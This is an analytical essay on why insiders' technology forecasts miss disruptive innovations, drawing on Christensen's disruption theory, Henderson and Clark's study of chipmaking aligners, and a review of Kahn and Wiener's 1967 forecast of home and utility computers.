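# Why established companies' technology forecasts tend to miss disruptive innovations, and what this means for expert opinion on AI

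## The claim and the terms it uses

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and techniques people will have, when, and how widely they will use them. It became an organised activity after the Second World War. In 1945 a committee under Theodore von Karman surveyed the war's technical developments for the US Army Air Forces and discussed what research should follow. The RAND Corporation, whose early work included forecasting for the Air Force, developed new methods over the next two decades. Private companies took up the practice in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a survey of the field written for the Department of Defense.

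Forecasters usually consult the people who know an industry best, who tend to be the people working in it. An old complaint is that these insiders, when asked where the next breakthroughs will come from, describe better versions of what their industry already sells.

The business version of the claim comes from Bower and Christensen (1995). *Disruptive Technologies* observes that leading companies regularly fail to stay on top when technologies or markets change, and that this pattern was especially striking in computing. IBM dominated the market for mainframes, the large computers of the 1950s and 1960s, but missed the emergence of minicomputers by years, even though they were technically much simpler. Digital Equipment Corporation succeeded with minicomputers, but its chief executive, Ken Olsen, then dismissed desktop machines as toys for playing video games and publicly predicted that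 they would fail with businesses. Harvard Magazine's *Clayton Christensen on disruptive innovation* adds that the other minicomputer makers collapsed at about the same time, which is hard to explain by one man's bad judgement.

Looser versions of the claim are common. A writer for the news site Quartz blames failed predictions on the assumption that "the new thing would compete on the terms of the existing thing". The consultancy Arthur D. Little warns that executives think linearly and that experts in narrow fields may do the same. Evans (2017) wrote in *Asking the wrong questions* that when technology changes fundamentally, people do not so much get their predictions wrong as "make predictions about the wrong things".

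Four separate claims are packed in here:

- Insiders forecast by extrapolation, that is, by continuing a past trend.
- Because they extrapolate, they leave out disruptive technologies.
- Outsiders do better.
- What holds for companies and their products also holds for experts on artificial intelligence (AI).

An insider is someone whose expertise comes from working in the industry or field in question. Any of the four claims could be true even if the next were false. Extrapolation is sometimes an excellent method, as with Moore's law, which projects the past rate of improvement in computer processing into the future. And insiders could miss a technology that everyone else missed too, which would give no reason to prefer outsiders.

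People recommend outsiders as forecasters more confidently than the evidence supports. The National Research Council committee called it a common mistake to survey only older, well-established experts, and wanted younger researchers and entrepreneurs on forecasting panels. But it offered this as an idea to test, by tracking how answers differ between age groups. The Forecasting Research Institute, which builds on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work, now puts questions about AI progress to panels that include subject experts and people with a record of skilled forecasting, which makes it possible to compare the two groups' forecasts.

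### Sustaining and disruptive technologies

Clayton Christensen, the Harvard Business School professor who introduced most of these terms, classified innovations by their effect on performance measures, the quantities an industry and its customers use to rank products. A sustaining technology improves a product on the measures its present customers value. A disruptive technology starts out worse on those measures, sells first at the bottom of the market or to people who were not buying at all, and later improves enough to take over the main market.

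*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) uses the transistor radio as an example. In the 1950s RCA was an established company, a firm already selling in the market when the new technology arrived. It used transistors in the markets it already served with vacuum tubes. Sony was an entrant, a firm new to the market. Its pocket radios were much worse than living-room sets, but it sold them to teenagers who had no radio of their own. As transistors improved, Sony moved on to televisions and eventually displaced companies like RCA.

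RCA knew about the transistor, which was a sustaining innovation for RCA but a disruptive one for Sony. Christensen and colleagues therefore say that no innovation is inherently disruptive. Whether it is disruptive depends on who sells it, to whom, and how that firm makes its money. The internet, for example, helped catalogue retailers do what they were already doing but hurt shops that could not use it to cut their costs.

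Sustaining innovations can be large. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth* counts breakthrough leaps as sustaining if they improve performance on the established measure. An insider who forecasts a thousandfold improvement in what customers already pay for is therefore still forecasting a sustaining technology, and may well be right.

Danneels (2004) complained in *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* that Christensen never set out clear criteria for what counts as disruptive. DVDs always had a better picture than videocassettes, Amazon began in the mainstream book market, and digital cameras cost more than film cameras to buy, though less to use. These cases are hard to classify if disruptive products must start out inferior or cheap, or among marginal customers. Danneels preferred to define a disruptive technology as one that changes the performance measures on which firms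 compete, but also asked when the label starts to apply. If a technology counts as disruptive only once it has pushed out the established firms, nobody can identify one in advance.

Researchers have tested whether the theory can predict outcomes. Christensen and colleagues report that predictions published in 2004 for six industries came out right in four. In another test, researchers who did not know the outcomes used only the business plans to classify 48 ventures that Intel had launched internally. The theory helped to predict which ventures survived, and the result was statistically significant. Business students also made better guesses about the same ventures after being taught some of the theory's basics. These results are modest. Christensen and colleagues call the samples small, and survival is a crude measure of taking over a market. Christensen also applied the theory to the iPhone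 and wrongly concluded that it would probably fail, because it was better and more expensive than its rivals. Still, a definition that can produce a wrong forecast has some content, because it sorts technologies by features that people can observe before the outcome.

### The broader sense, and a circle

Most people who say "disruptive" mean something vaguer. Uber is the stock example of a disruptive company, yet Christensen denied that it was one, as Hutt (2016) explained to readers of the World Economic Forum's website. Applying the word to any shake-up of an industry is "much too broad a usage", in the view of Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*

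Respectable sources also use the term broadly, however. The National Research Council committee defines a disruptive technology as one that "triggers sudden and unexpected effects", which a defence ministry can reasonably worry about. This definition includes much that Christensen's leaves out. One of the committee's six categories consists of technologies that replace an existing one with something superior, such as the jet engine. In Christensen's terms, a faster engine for customers who already want speed looks like a textbook sustaining technology.

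The claim that experts fail to foresee disruptive technologies becomes circular if "disruptive" is used in the broad sense. The National Research Council committee wrote that a technology is often called disruptive because "few, if any, experts" thought it would be ready so soon, or because they badly underestimated its impact. No collection of old forecasts could refute the claim, since any technology that experts did foresee would not count as disruptive.

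The claim is not entirely circular, because experts may foresee a device and be surprised only by its effects, and one can still ask how often surprises happen or whether some groups are surprised less often. But testing it requires a list of important innovations chosen without regard to whether they came as a surprise, for example by how many people ended up using them. Christensen's narrow sense of "disruptive" also avoids the problem, provided that whoever applies it looks at the product's early performance and early buyers, not at what later happened to the established firms.

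### Forecasting a device and forecasting its market

The National Research Council committee defined technology forecasting to include both a technology's performance and its "rate of diffusion", but the two are better kept separate. A technology forecast is a prediction that a technical capability will exist by some date, and a market forecast is a prediction of how much of a product people will buy or use by some date. Olsen's remark about desktop computers was a market forecast because the machines already existed, and he was wrong about who would want them.

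The committee suggested that experts may neglect a technology either because they do not appreciate how much it could change, as with the shift from propellers to jets, or because its market is not obvious, as with the World Wide Web. GPS, the satellite navigation system, belongs with the Web. Its military designers knew what it could do but did not foresee that people would use it for driving, jogging or finding lost pets.

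*Discovering New and Emerging Markets*, a chapter of Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*, opens with "Markets that do not exist cannot be analyzed" and goes on to call the uses of a disruptive technology unknowable at the time of its development. It therefore advises managers to plan to learn by trying things out with customers. If that is right, it undercuts the idea that outsiders forecast better. Sony need not have known more than RCA about the future of the transistor, since it had less to lose by finding out.

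### Omissions and false alarms

Forecasters make two kinds of error: omissions, which are important innovations they left out or rated too low, and false alarms, which are innovations they predicted that did not arrive in time. Stories about narrow-minded insiders are nearly all about omissions, but old forecasts also contain many false alarms. For example, Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, reviewed a 1967 list of expected innovations and found personal flying platforms, human hibernation and undersea colonies.

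Counting only one kind of error gives absurd results. Suppose that five out of 100 candidate technologies will turn out to matter. A cautious forecaster names four, including two of the five, which makes three omissions and two false alarms. An enthusiast names 60, including all five, which makes no omissions and 55 false alarms. Counting only omissions would rank the enthusiast well ahead, even though a company deciding where to spend its research money would get far more from the cautious list, where half the entries matter, than from the enthusiast's, where one in twelve does.

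Outsiders may seem better at forecasting than they are, because the ones people remember are those who made a bold call and were right. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme outcomes are rare, and cautious forecasters seldom predict them. People who overreact to the signals they receive predict them more often, so they make up many of those who are right when a rare event occurs. Denrell and Fang found this pattern in a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts. Anyone deciding whether to take a visionary's advice would therefore need to see all of that person's other predictions.

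The choice of which forecasts to examine can mislead us just as much. Thomas Watson Sr., the chairman of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. An article excerpted by the IT History Society calls the quotation a misleading guide to what experts thought, and notes that Watson's son, about twenty years later, saw no real limit to the industry's growth. Scientific American has published a collection of confident dismissals of Apple, including Michael Dell's advice in 1997 to shut the company down and return the money to shareholders. Because the compiler was looking for mistakes, we can't use the collection to estimate how often computer executives were wrong.

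Readers do not correct for this, even when they know about it. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* describes an experiment in which people saw examples of successful firms whose founders had either all graduated from college or all dropped out, and then bet on a new firm. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but those who had seen the dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout than those who had seen the graduates.

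According to Danneels, Christensen's case studies have a similar weakness because they all concern disruptive technologies that succeeded. Iridium, a global satellite telephone system, had the potential to disrupt but failed. An established telephone company would have been right to ignore it, but a history of successful disruptions would leave out that correct decision.

A fair test has to choose its forecasts before anyone looks at the outcomes, for example by taking every item on a published list or every answer to a survey. Much of the older material comes from Delphi surveys, a method that RAND developed. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, receive an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers over several rounds. This keeps a dominant personality from swaying the group, but it pushes the experts towards consensus, and some researchers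 believe it suppresses valuable minority views.

When forecasters state probabilities, a fixed set of forecasts also allows a check of their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. The compilers of the 1967 list gave no percentages but called their hundred innovations "very likely". *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, so the compilers were evidently overconfident.

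### Foreseeing and acting

A company's collapse is poor evidence about its forecasts. Xerox invented much of the technology of personal computing in the 1970s and then mishandled the opportunity, even though its researchers could imagine more than better photocopiers. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, retells this story from the book *Fumbling the Future*. It also recalls a 1993 AT&T commercial that showed people paying tolls without stopping and reading books on a computer.

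Christensen's theory is largely about failures to act. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* lists established firms' ability to respond to the disruptive innovation as one of the theory's elements. According to *Foundations for Growth*, these firms lack the motivation to respond because the new customers are unattractive to them. In Christensen's interviews, managers of disk-drive firms described how money kept going to products for large, familiar markets even when senior managers had foreseen enough to decide explicitly to pursue the new ones.

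Other established firms may not have noticed the innovation. When an entrant sells to people who previously bought nothing, Christensen and colleagues write, established firms tend to ignore it or "may not even detect" it. Only failing to detect it is a failure of forecasting. The marketing scholar Gerard Tellis, whom the National Research Council committee quotes, blames both a lack of vision of the mass market and an unwillingness to redirect assets towards it. Sales figures and bankruptcy filings look the same in either case, so finding out which was at work in a given company requires dated documents in which its people wrote down what they expected.

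## Theories of why insiders forecast more of the same

Writers on innovation have proposed at least six causes for insiders' supposed failure to foresee disruptive innovations. Some would distort what insiders believe, so their written forecasts should contain the resulting errors. Others would affect only what companies do, in which case the evidence should be in budgets, and the forecasts should be sound.

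### Extrapolation along one performance measure

The simplest explanation is that insiders extrapolate the measure their industry uses to rank its products. Disk drive makers forecast more capacity, and aircraft engine makers forecast more thrust. The National Research Council committee argues more generally that, although all forecasting methods depend to some degree on historical data, relying exclusively on such data "inevitably leads to an overemphasis on evolutionary innovation" and leaves people open to surprise from rapid or nonlinear change. The committee calls this the "evolutionary bias".

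If insiders forecast more of the same mainly out of a habit of extrapolating, the fault is in what they believe. Their old forecasts should then be good on quantities and poor on new kinds of product, and the products they left out should be ones that scored badly on the industry's measure at the time. Forecasts that were equally good on both would be evidence against this theory. So would forecasts that also got the quantities wrong, because the problem would then be forecasting in general rather than extrapolation.

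Forecasters can also use extrapolation to predict that one technology will replace another. The National Research Council committee describes Fisher-Pry substitution analysis, which fits an S-shaped curve to past data to estimate when a product is nearing maturity and likely to give way to a newer one. The method becomes unreliable when the causes of a trend change, or when the forecaster has plotted only one of the relevant trends.

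Christensen's theory compares how the performance a product offers and the performance buyers need change over time. Christensen and Bower (1996) observe in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms* that technical progress can outpace what a market demands, which is how a disruptive technology catches up with buyers' needs.

How long it takes is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that an entrant's product has 10% of the performance mainstream buyers need. It improves by 50% a year, while the need grows by 20% a year. The ratio of performance offered to performance needed then grows each year by a factor of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, so after t years it is 0.10 × 1.25^t. The product is good enough when this ratio reaches 1, which happens when 1.25^t = 10:

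t = ln(10) / ln(1.25) ≈ 10.3 years

After five years the ratio is still only about 31%, so an insider who makes a five-year forecast will correctly call the product inadequate. A company that made a new five-year forecast every year would be right to dismiss the product six years in a row, but would have to reverse that judgment in its seventh forecast.

The entrant looks even less threatening in ordinary units. If the need is 100 today and the product is at 10, the gap is 90. Five years later the need is about 249 and the product about 76, so the gap has grown to 173. It keeps widening until well into the seventh year, even though the product meets a growing share of the need throughout. An ordinary graph of these figures shows the entrant falling further behind, while a logarithmic one shows two straight lines converging.

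The date is also sensitive to the assumed rate of improvement. If the product improves by 40% a year instead of 50%, it needs about 15 years to catch up, and at 60% it needs about eight. An insider who knew the rate only to within ten points either way could not say whether the threat would arrive within a decade. The date depends too on whose needs the insider has in mind. Buyers who require only 30% as much as the mainstream would find the product good enough after about five years, so a forecast that is right about a company's customers could be wrong about everyone else.

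### Listening to present customers

Bower and Christensen blame good management. Managers are supposed to ask, before launching a product, whether their customers want it, how big the market will be and whether the investment will be profitable. The better they do this, the more closely their spending follows the needs of existing customers.

In a 1996 paper, Christensen and Bower modeled this process using a study of the disk-drive industry. In their model, money and support inside a company go to projects for powerful customers, while projects for customers who do not exist yet languish. They found that established disk-drive firms led the industry even in radical technologies when their customers wanted them, but failed to develop simpler technologies that were at first useful only in emerging markets.

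If customers are the cause, insiders' forecasts should depend on who wants a product rather than how novel it is. Insiders should foresee difficult new components quite well and miss easy products meant for customers they don't serve. That pattern would be hard to explain by a lack of imagination or technical skill. The customer explanation would be weakened if established firms neglected novel products that their biggest customers were asking for, or if entrants with no customers to consult neglected the same products that established firms do.

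Most of the argument is about what companies do, but customers also affect what a company believes when it uses their answers as its market forecast. If mainframe users say they don't want a small computer, the firm that asked them may conclude that the market for small computers is negligible. Its mistake is to treat an accurate answer about those users as an answer about all potential buyers. Christensen thought that errors of belief did occur in the disk drive industry. *Discovering New and Emerging Markets* describes experts there as skilled at forecasting sustaining markets but unable to identify disruptive opportunities.

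### The growth arithmetic of large firms

In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen argued that large companies find small markets unattractive because they need more new sales to grow at the same rate. To grow by 20% next year, a firm with sales of $40 million needs $8 million of new sales, while a firm with sales of $4 billion needs $800 million.

Suppose a new market is worth $20 million a year. The small firm can meet its target by winning 40% of it, but the large firm would get only 2.5% of the growth it wants even if it won the entire market. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Foundations for Growth* points out that every major market was small and poorly defined when it began. Yet large companies always give priority to projects aimed at markets that are already large and obvious.

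This explanation doesn't require anyone's forecast to be wrong, because two firms could hold the same correct forecast and make different choices. It does require companies to judge projects by the growth they bring within a year or two, since a firm willing to count sales ten years away has no reason to ignore a market it expects to be large by then. It also implies that larger firms should be more reluctant to enter new markets. If small established firms hold back as much as giant ones do, the amount of growth they need is not what stops them.

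The need for large markets could still distort written forecasts. A manager who needs an $800 million market to get a project approved has a reason to forecast one. That would lead companies to predict markets that never appear, whereas they are usually criticized for missing disruptive innovations.

Costs can discourage established firms in a similar way. In *The Trap of Marginal Thinking*, Christensen recalls telling executives that they would need a new sales force for disruptive products, because these would go to different customers for different purposes. The executives would reply that a new sales force cost too much and that they had to use the existing one. Entrants had no existing sales force to compare it with, so they just said it was time to create one. Here too, the executives could have objected to the cost without doubting that the new customers existed.

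### Knowledge built around the existing design

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) gives a much more detailed account of mistaken belief. Henderson and Clark distinguish knowledge of a product's components from knowledge of how the components work together, which they call architectural knowledge. Their example is a company that makes large ceiling fans. For that company, a better motor is an incremental improvement, while central air conditioning is a radical innovation because it needs compressors, refrigerants and engineers who understand them. A portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls as a ceiling fan, but they interact differently in a small fan that stands in the room. Henderson and Clark call this an architectural innovation, which links familiar components in a new way.

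One theory traces the insiders' difficulty to how companies organize their work around an established design. Early in an industry's life, companies try many arrangements of a product's parts. Once the industry settles on a dominant design, such as the petrol car with its engine connected to the wheels through a transmission, they stop experimenting with the arrangement and refine the parts. They set up a group for each main component, and the groups learn whom to talk to, what information they can ignore and which solutions to try first. For example, the people designing a fan's controls need to know the motor's torque but almost nothing about what the motor is made of.

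These habits save time and eventually become automatic. When the arrangement of parts changes, the habits persist and may screen out the information that would reveal the change. A radical innovation causes less of this confusion because everyone can see that it calls for new skills. Henderson and Clark's theory therefore implies that insiders should misjudge modest-looking rearrangements of familiar parts more often than they overlook the need for new science.

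Henderson and Clark examined this idea in the market for photolithographic aligners, chipmaking machines that position a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and expose the wafer to light. They gathered data on every product development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. The industry went through four architectural innovations, and each time the leading firm failed to make the transition. In nearly every case the established firm had invested heavily in the new generation of equipment, which is evidence against the view that such firms lose because they lack motivation.

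In 1973 Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners, in which the mask touches the wafer. Contact can damage the mask, so Kasper introduced a machine that could also hold the mask a small distance away, which is called proximity alignment. The mechanism that sets the gap only has to separate the mask and wafer during lining up in a contact aligner, but in a proximity aligner it must hold them precisely parallel during the exposure. Whether it can do so depends on how it works with the rest of the machine. Kasper slightly modified its old mechanism and treated the new aligner as a routine addition to its product line.

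When users complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed many of the problems on users' errors in processing wafers, which it believed had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. Canon then released a much better proximity aligner. A Kasper team evaluated it by the criteria they used for their own machines, overlooked the redesigned gap mechanism, and called it "merely a copy". Kasper left the industry in 1981.

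The Kasper team misjudged a machine that already existed, whereas Perkin-Elmer's mistake was closer to a failed forecast. Perkin-Elmer led the market with scanners, and in the late 1970s its engineers compared them with steppers, a newer type of aligner that exposes the wafer one area at a time. They accurately forecast the progress of the individual components in both systems, but did not foresee that better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would interact to give steppers a decisive advantage. Perkin-Elmer made 78% of all scanner sales up to 1986 but only 10% of first-generation stepper sales. Its engineers' forecasts would have scored well component by component, even though they were wrong on the question that mattered to the company.

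This is good evidence that insiders can misjudge a technology they understand in detail, but it has limits. Henderson and Clark did their interviews in 1987 and 1988, when people already knew the outcome, although they checked accounts against company records where they could. Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment, high-volume manufacturing and rapid changes of top management. And GCA, which took the lead from Perkin-Elmer and then lost it to Nikon, struggled to build a competitive machine even after it fully recognised the threat, so architectural knowledge can hamper what a company does as well as what it believes.

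It would count against the theory if people who had never worked with the old design misjudged the new one just as badly, or if insiders judged rearrangements of components as accurately as the components themselves. Either finding would be more than a minor exception, because many of the technologies that surprise people combine familiar parts. The National Research Council committee thought that the most disruptive effects often come from integrating well-understood technologies, and gave personal computers and smartphones as examples.

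### Hopes and careers

Insiders also have reasons to want particular futures. *How Identity Shapes Technological Predictions* (Silberzahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which participants played farmers or bakers. They looked at a graph of what they believed were wheat prices and predicted the future price, with a reward for accuracy. The farmers, who stood to gain from expensive wheat, consistently predicted higher prices than the bakers. Because accuracy was rewarded, the roles seem to have affected what participants believed, not just what they said.

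Silberzahn sees the same thing in the Théry report, a 1994 French report that recognised the Internet's significance but dismissed its potential. He attributes the error to the authors' identity and past successes. He may be right, but one mistaken report cannot show whether its authors were protecting their achievements or had weighed the evidence and got it wrong. The wheat experiment is more persuasive because it compares people with opposite interests.

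Wishful thinking can affect entrants with a new device to sell as well as established companies. Insiders would probably underrate their rivals' technology and entrants would probably overrate their own, so this bias gives no general reason to prefer entrants as forecasters. Researchers could test for wishful thinking by asking people with and without a stake in a technology to forecast the same thing. If their answers did not differ, wishful thinking would not be the explanation.

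Career concerns probably affect what insiders say more than what they believe. An engineer who publicly forecasts an improbable device may look foolish, but won't stand out for missing something that every colleague also missed. If so, anonymous forecasts should contain more odd ideas than signed ones. Fear of embarrassment is also a weaker explanation for omissions in Delphi surveys, because the answers are anonymous.

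### Who counts as an expert

The fault may also lie with the people who choose the forecasters. The National Research Council committee understood that many government lists of potentially disruptive technologies came from workshops or surveys of experts who were mostly over 40 and from Western, English-speaking countries. The US defence and intelligence communities relied almost entirely on domestic experts. The committee worried about "communal ignorance", which arises because like-minded people often form groups and may then be less willing to consider other views. It also warned that forecasters tend to assume future users will share present tastes, such as a preference for paper books over electronic ones.

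Even a panel without such bias can produce a conventional list because of how the organisers count the answers. Suppose 100 experts name ten technologies each and the organisers publish the 20 named most often. A technology that five experts foresaw will probably not make the list. The published forecast is therefore weak evidence of what individual insiders believed, and readers would need the experts' separate answers to find out.

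If narrow selection of experts is the cause, panels of different people should name different technologies, including some that the usual experts miss. The committee supports this only indirectly, citing research which suggests that younger people think more about the future, and that outstanding achievement peaks in the early 30s in pure mathematics and theoretical physics but in the later 40s and 50s in medicine. None of this research measures forecasting accuracy. The committee suggests matching the panel's ages to the length of the forecast. A 20-year forecast for medicine would include postdoctoral researchers in their 30s, because in 20 years they will be the age at which people tend to do outstanding work in the field.

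If a mixed panel left out the same technologies as a narrow one, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. A wider panel could also raise more false alarms. People who think a technology is impossible have little reason to answer a survey about when it will arrive, so a survey open to everyone may attract mainly enthusiasts.

### When a sensible list misses the winner

Sometimes there is no special reason why a forecast omits a technology that later succeeds. Suppose 50 candidate technologies each have a 2% chance of succeeding in the next 20 years, and their fates are independent. A forecaster who has to list the technologies that will probably succeed should name none of them. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

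So a forecaster who knew the odds perfectly would more often than not leave out something that later succeeded. Afterwards people would remember the one success and ask how an expert could have missed it. Naming all 50 would have avoided the omission but would have produced 49 false alarms on average.

The 64% figure assumes that the technologies succeed or fail independently. If all 50 depended on the same breakthrough and succeeded or failed together, the chance of any success would be only 2%. Real candidates presumably fall somewhere in between. In either case, the forecaster can improve on a bare list by adding that one of the unlikely technologies may well succeed. Similarly, the National Research Council committee asked forecasters to identify and evaluate "wild cards", innovations that are unlikely to emerge but would have a large effect if they did.

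Leaving one successful technology out of a forecast does not prove bias, but a pattern of such omissions might. Suppose insiders gave each of 500 independent candidate technologies a 2% chance of success. About ten should succeed, so if 40 did, the insiders' probabilities were too low. If most of those 40 had also scored badly on the industry's favourite performance measure, extrapolation would be a plausible explanation. If they had scored well but appealed only to people who were not yet customers, a better explanation would be the insiders' habit of asking present customers what they want.

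## What a famous 1967 forecast said about computers

The best-known example of experts missing a disruptive technology is a list of one hundred expected innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Kahn was an American nuclear strategist who did his early research at RAND, co-founded a think tank called the Hudson Institute in 1961, and turned to long-range forecasting in the mid-1960s. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, he and Wiener put five years of the institute's work into a book, *The Year 2000*, which Kahn's biographer called "the fundamental text" of futurology.

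The usual complaint is that Kahn and Wiener failed to foresee the personal computer. Yet their list included a home computer.

### The items on the list

The list also appeared that summer in Daedalus, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in a paper called *The Next Thirty-Three Years*. There Kahn and Wiener (1967) introduced it as a hundred areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur", and insisted that none was "merely an obvious minor improvement on what currently exists". Three of the entries bear directly on the personal computer:

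- Item 75 was "Shared-time (public and interconnected) computers", which homes and businesses would generally be able to use "on a metered basis".
- Item 81 was personal pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones", together with "other personal electronic equipment" for communicating, computing and processing data.
- Item 84 was "Home computers to 'run' the household and communicate with outside world".

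Several other entries describe things people now do with computers. Item 72 included instantaneous mail delivery and retrieving library material at home. Item 76 included computers that translate, teach, diagnose illness and act, to some degree, as a "general intellectual collaborator".

Journalists noticed the home computer at once. The New Zealand Press Association's *Year 2000*, an August 1967 news report on the *Daedalus* issue, had "Home Computers" in its headline. Its selection from Kahn's hundred items included home computers, the pocket telephone, programmed dreams, and artificial moons for lighting large areas at night.

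Kay read the same paper three decades later and came to a different view. He credited Kahn and Wiener with foreseeing fax machines, electronic banking and the mobile phone. But he thought they had not anticipated miniaturisation, or processing so cheap that people would own a computer instead of using "a terminal to a central mega computer".

That criticism is too harsh on Kahn and Wiener's list, which includes miniature devices such as a pocket phone and, in item 83, a very small battery-operated television costing less than $20. The giant central machine does appear in the same issue of *Daedalus*, but in an essay by the sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission behind the issue. Bell (1967), in *The Year 2000*, expected a national computer utility with "tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices". He also thought computers would change intellectual life and organisations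 more than people's daily lives. Kahn and Wiener's item 75 describes the same utility in one line. Item 84 seems to describe something else, although the entry is so brief that it could, at a stretch, be read as a terminal.

The two items are compatible. A popular forecast of 1968, reproduced on the website Terra Media, predicted that families would reserve time on a city or regional computer, which would bill them as other utilities did. They would also have a "household computer" that placed their shopping orders and deducted the cost from their bank balance.

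### The computer utility

The idea behind item 75 was one of the most popular in 1960s computing. It came from time-sharing, in which one large computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. *The Computer Utility and the Community* (Fano, 1967) described a working example at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). About 180 typewriter-like terminals, some in people's homes, could dial either of two IBM computers. Each computer could serve up to 30 people at once and usually answered simple requests within a few seconds.

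Once people could use a distant computer by telephone, it was natural to compare computing with electricity. Greenberger (1964) did so in detail in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an article in The Atlantic. Greenberger, a professor of industrial management at MIT, calculated that three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about 30,000 additions, before overheads. The price of computing was falling steadily, while electricity rates had been stable for twenty years. Generating stations are expensive, and their owners have to build enough capacity for the busiest hour because they cannot store electricity. Greenberger thought the same would be true of computing, and that the huge programs needed to run such a service would add to the cost. He therefore expected very large suppliers, perhaps a regulated monopoly.

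Greenberger also saw weaknesses in the analogy. Dividing a computer's time among many small users could raise the cost to several times what a simple calculation suggested. An electrical appliance has its function built in, whereas a terminal of the time did little more than pass information to and from the central machine. He expected this difference to shrink as people designed more specialised terminals.

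He forecast that, barring unforeseen obstacles, an online interactive service from an information utility might be "as commonplace by 2000 AD as telephone service is today". Customers would shop from catalogues at home, consult automatic libraries and pay with cards that checked their balance at a central exchange. This description of what people would do with computers has held up very well, but the forecast was less accurate about the equipment, because by 2000 people mostly reached such services through computers they owned.

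The case for sharing a machine depended on the cost of computing and the cost of connecting users, and the forecasters could already see computing getting cheaper relative to connection. Fano reported that terminals and communications made up about 20% of the cost of running the MIT system, and expected them eventually to cost more than the computing in most cases. Baran (1967) wrote in *The Coming Computer Utility*, a RAND paper on regulation, that the cost of computing was dropping so fast that communication was already the overriding cost limit on connecting many users to one machine.

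Some invented figures show why that mattered. Suppose a user's share of a central computer costs $80 a month for computing and $20 for the telephone line. A private machine doing the same work costs $320 a month, because it stands idle most of the time. Both arrangements need a keyboard and screen, so those can be left out. If the cost of computing halves every two years and the line charge stays the same, the two cost the same after t years, when

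320 × 2^(−t/2) = 80 × 2^(−t/2) + 20

This gives 2^(t/2) = 12, so the private machine becomes cheaper after about 7.2 years. The falling price of computing, which had made the utility look affordable, would also have removed the main reason for sharing. But if line charges had fallen just as quickly, the shared machine would have stayed cheaper indefinitely. A forecaster who extrapolated only the price of computing could not have known which would happen.

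Anyone who scored item 75, the computer utility, as a failure in 1985 would have had to reconsider by 2015. History of Information, a reference website, credits the Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill with predicting the main features of cloud computing in his 1966 book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility*. Those features, which include online provision, the illusion of unlimited supply and the comparison with the electricity industry, became widely established in the 2010s. Some caution is in order, since a vague forecast is easy to match to later events. *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again* (2017), an article in a journal of computing history, notes that "computer utility" was hard to define precisely even in the 1960s, and that people have revived the term along with the confusion about what it means.

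### What the forecasters missed

The forecasters anticipated the device, as items 81 and 84 show. *The Computer in Your Future* (Ware, 1967), another RAND paper, also predicted computers that would be "small, powerful, inexpensive, and easy to use". Ware expected computing power to be as readily available as telephone service too, so he evidently saw no conflict between small machines and a computing utility.

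Home computers of a sort already existed. The Computer History Museum describes ECHO IV, a computer the Sutherland family kept in their basement. In 1967 Ruth Sutherland spoke about living with it and surveyed home economics teachers on what such a machine might do for them. Two years later Honeywell advertised a Kitchen Computer for storing recipes. It cost over $10,000, the price of a small suburban house, according to *A house is a machine for living in* in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

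The lack of a price was a more serious gap. Kahn and Wiener named prices for other products, such as a $20 television and photocopies at less than a cent a page, but not for a home computer, so item 84 could describe anything from a luxury for rich families to something most households would own. Specialists who did forecast prices could still misjudge quantities. In *Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997), the computer designer Gordon Bell looked back at price forecasts he had made 22 years earlier. They had held up, but he had not foreseen high-volume manufacturing or sales of 100 million personal computers a year.

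The utility's advocates were mostly wrong about ownership for the period they had in mind. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, came close to seeing why. In a 1970 conference paper, McCarthy (1972) proposed giving every home a keyboard and screen connected by telephone to a time-shared computer. A suitable terminal then cost about $10,000, and he expected the price to fall to between $500 and $1,000 by 1975. His estimate assumed that the terminal would contain a minicomputer and its own integrated-circuit memory. He was therefore forecasting a cheap computer in every home, but he regarded it as a terminal for the time-shared computer.

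The predictions about how computers would be used have the most mixed record. McCarthy described reading the news on a screen, comparing sellers, checking other customers' opinions of a product, and editing and filing documents. He also predicted that intrusive advertising would disappear, because readers would have programs to screen it out. Kahn and Wiener's phrase about running the household suggests something closer to the Kitchen Computer. Their other entries cover work, education and communication, but not computer games.

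There is still some case for calling the home computer an omission, on the ground that Kahn and Wiener rated it too low. They regarded the first 25 items as clear examples of progress and the next 25 as controversial. They added the last fifty, which include 75, 81 and 84, because the items were interesting and to show how easy such a list was to produce. They failed to single out the home computer, but they did not rank the items by importance, and they said that each of the hundred was important enough to make a significant change by itself.

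### How the list scored

Albright recruited eight judges, with a mix of industrial and academic backgrounds, to score all one hundred forecasts independently. They used a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that had come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that had come true.
3. "Not Yet": something that might still happen.
4. "Oops": wrong.
5. "What?": short for "What were they thinking?"

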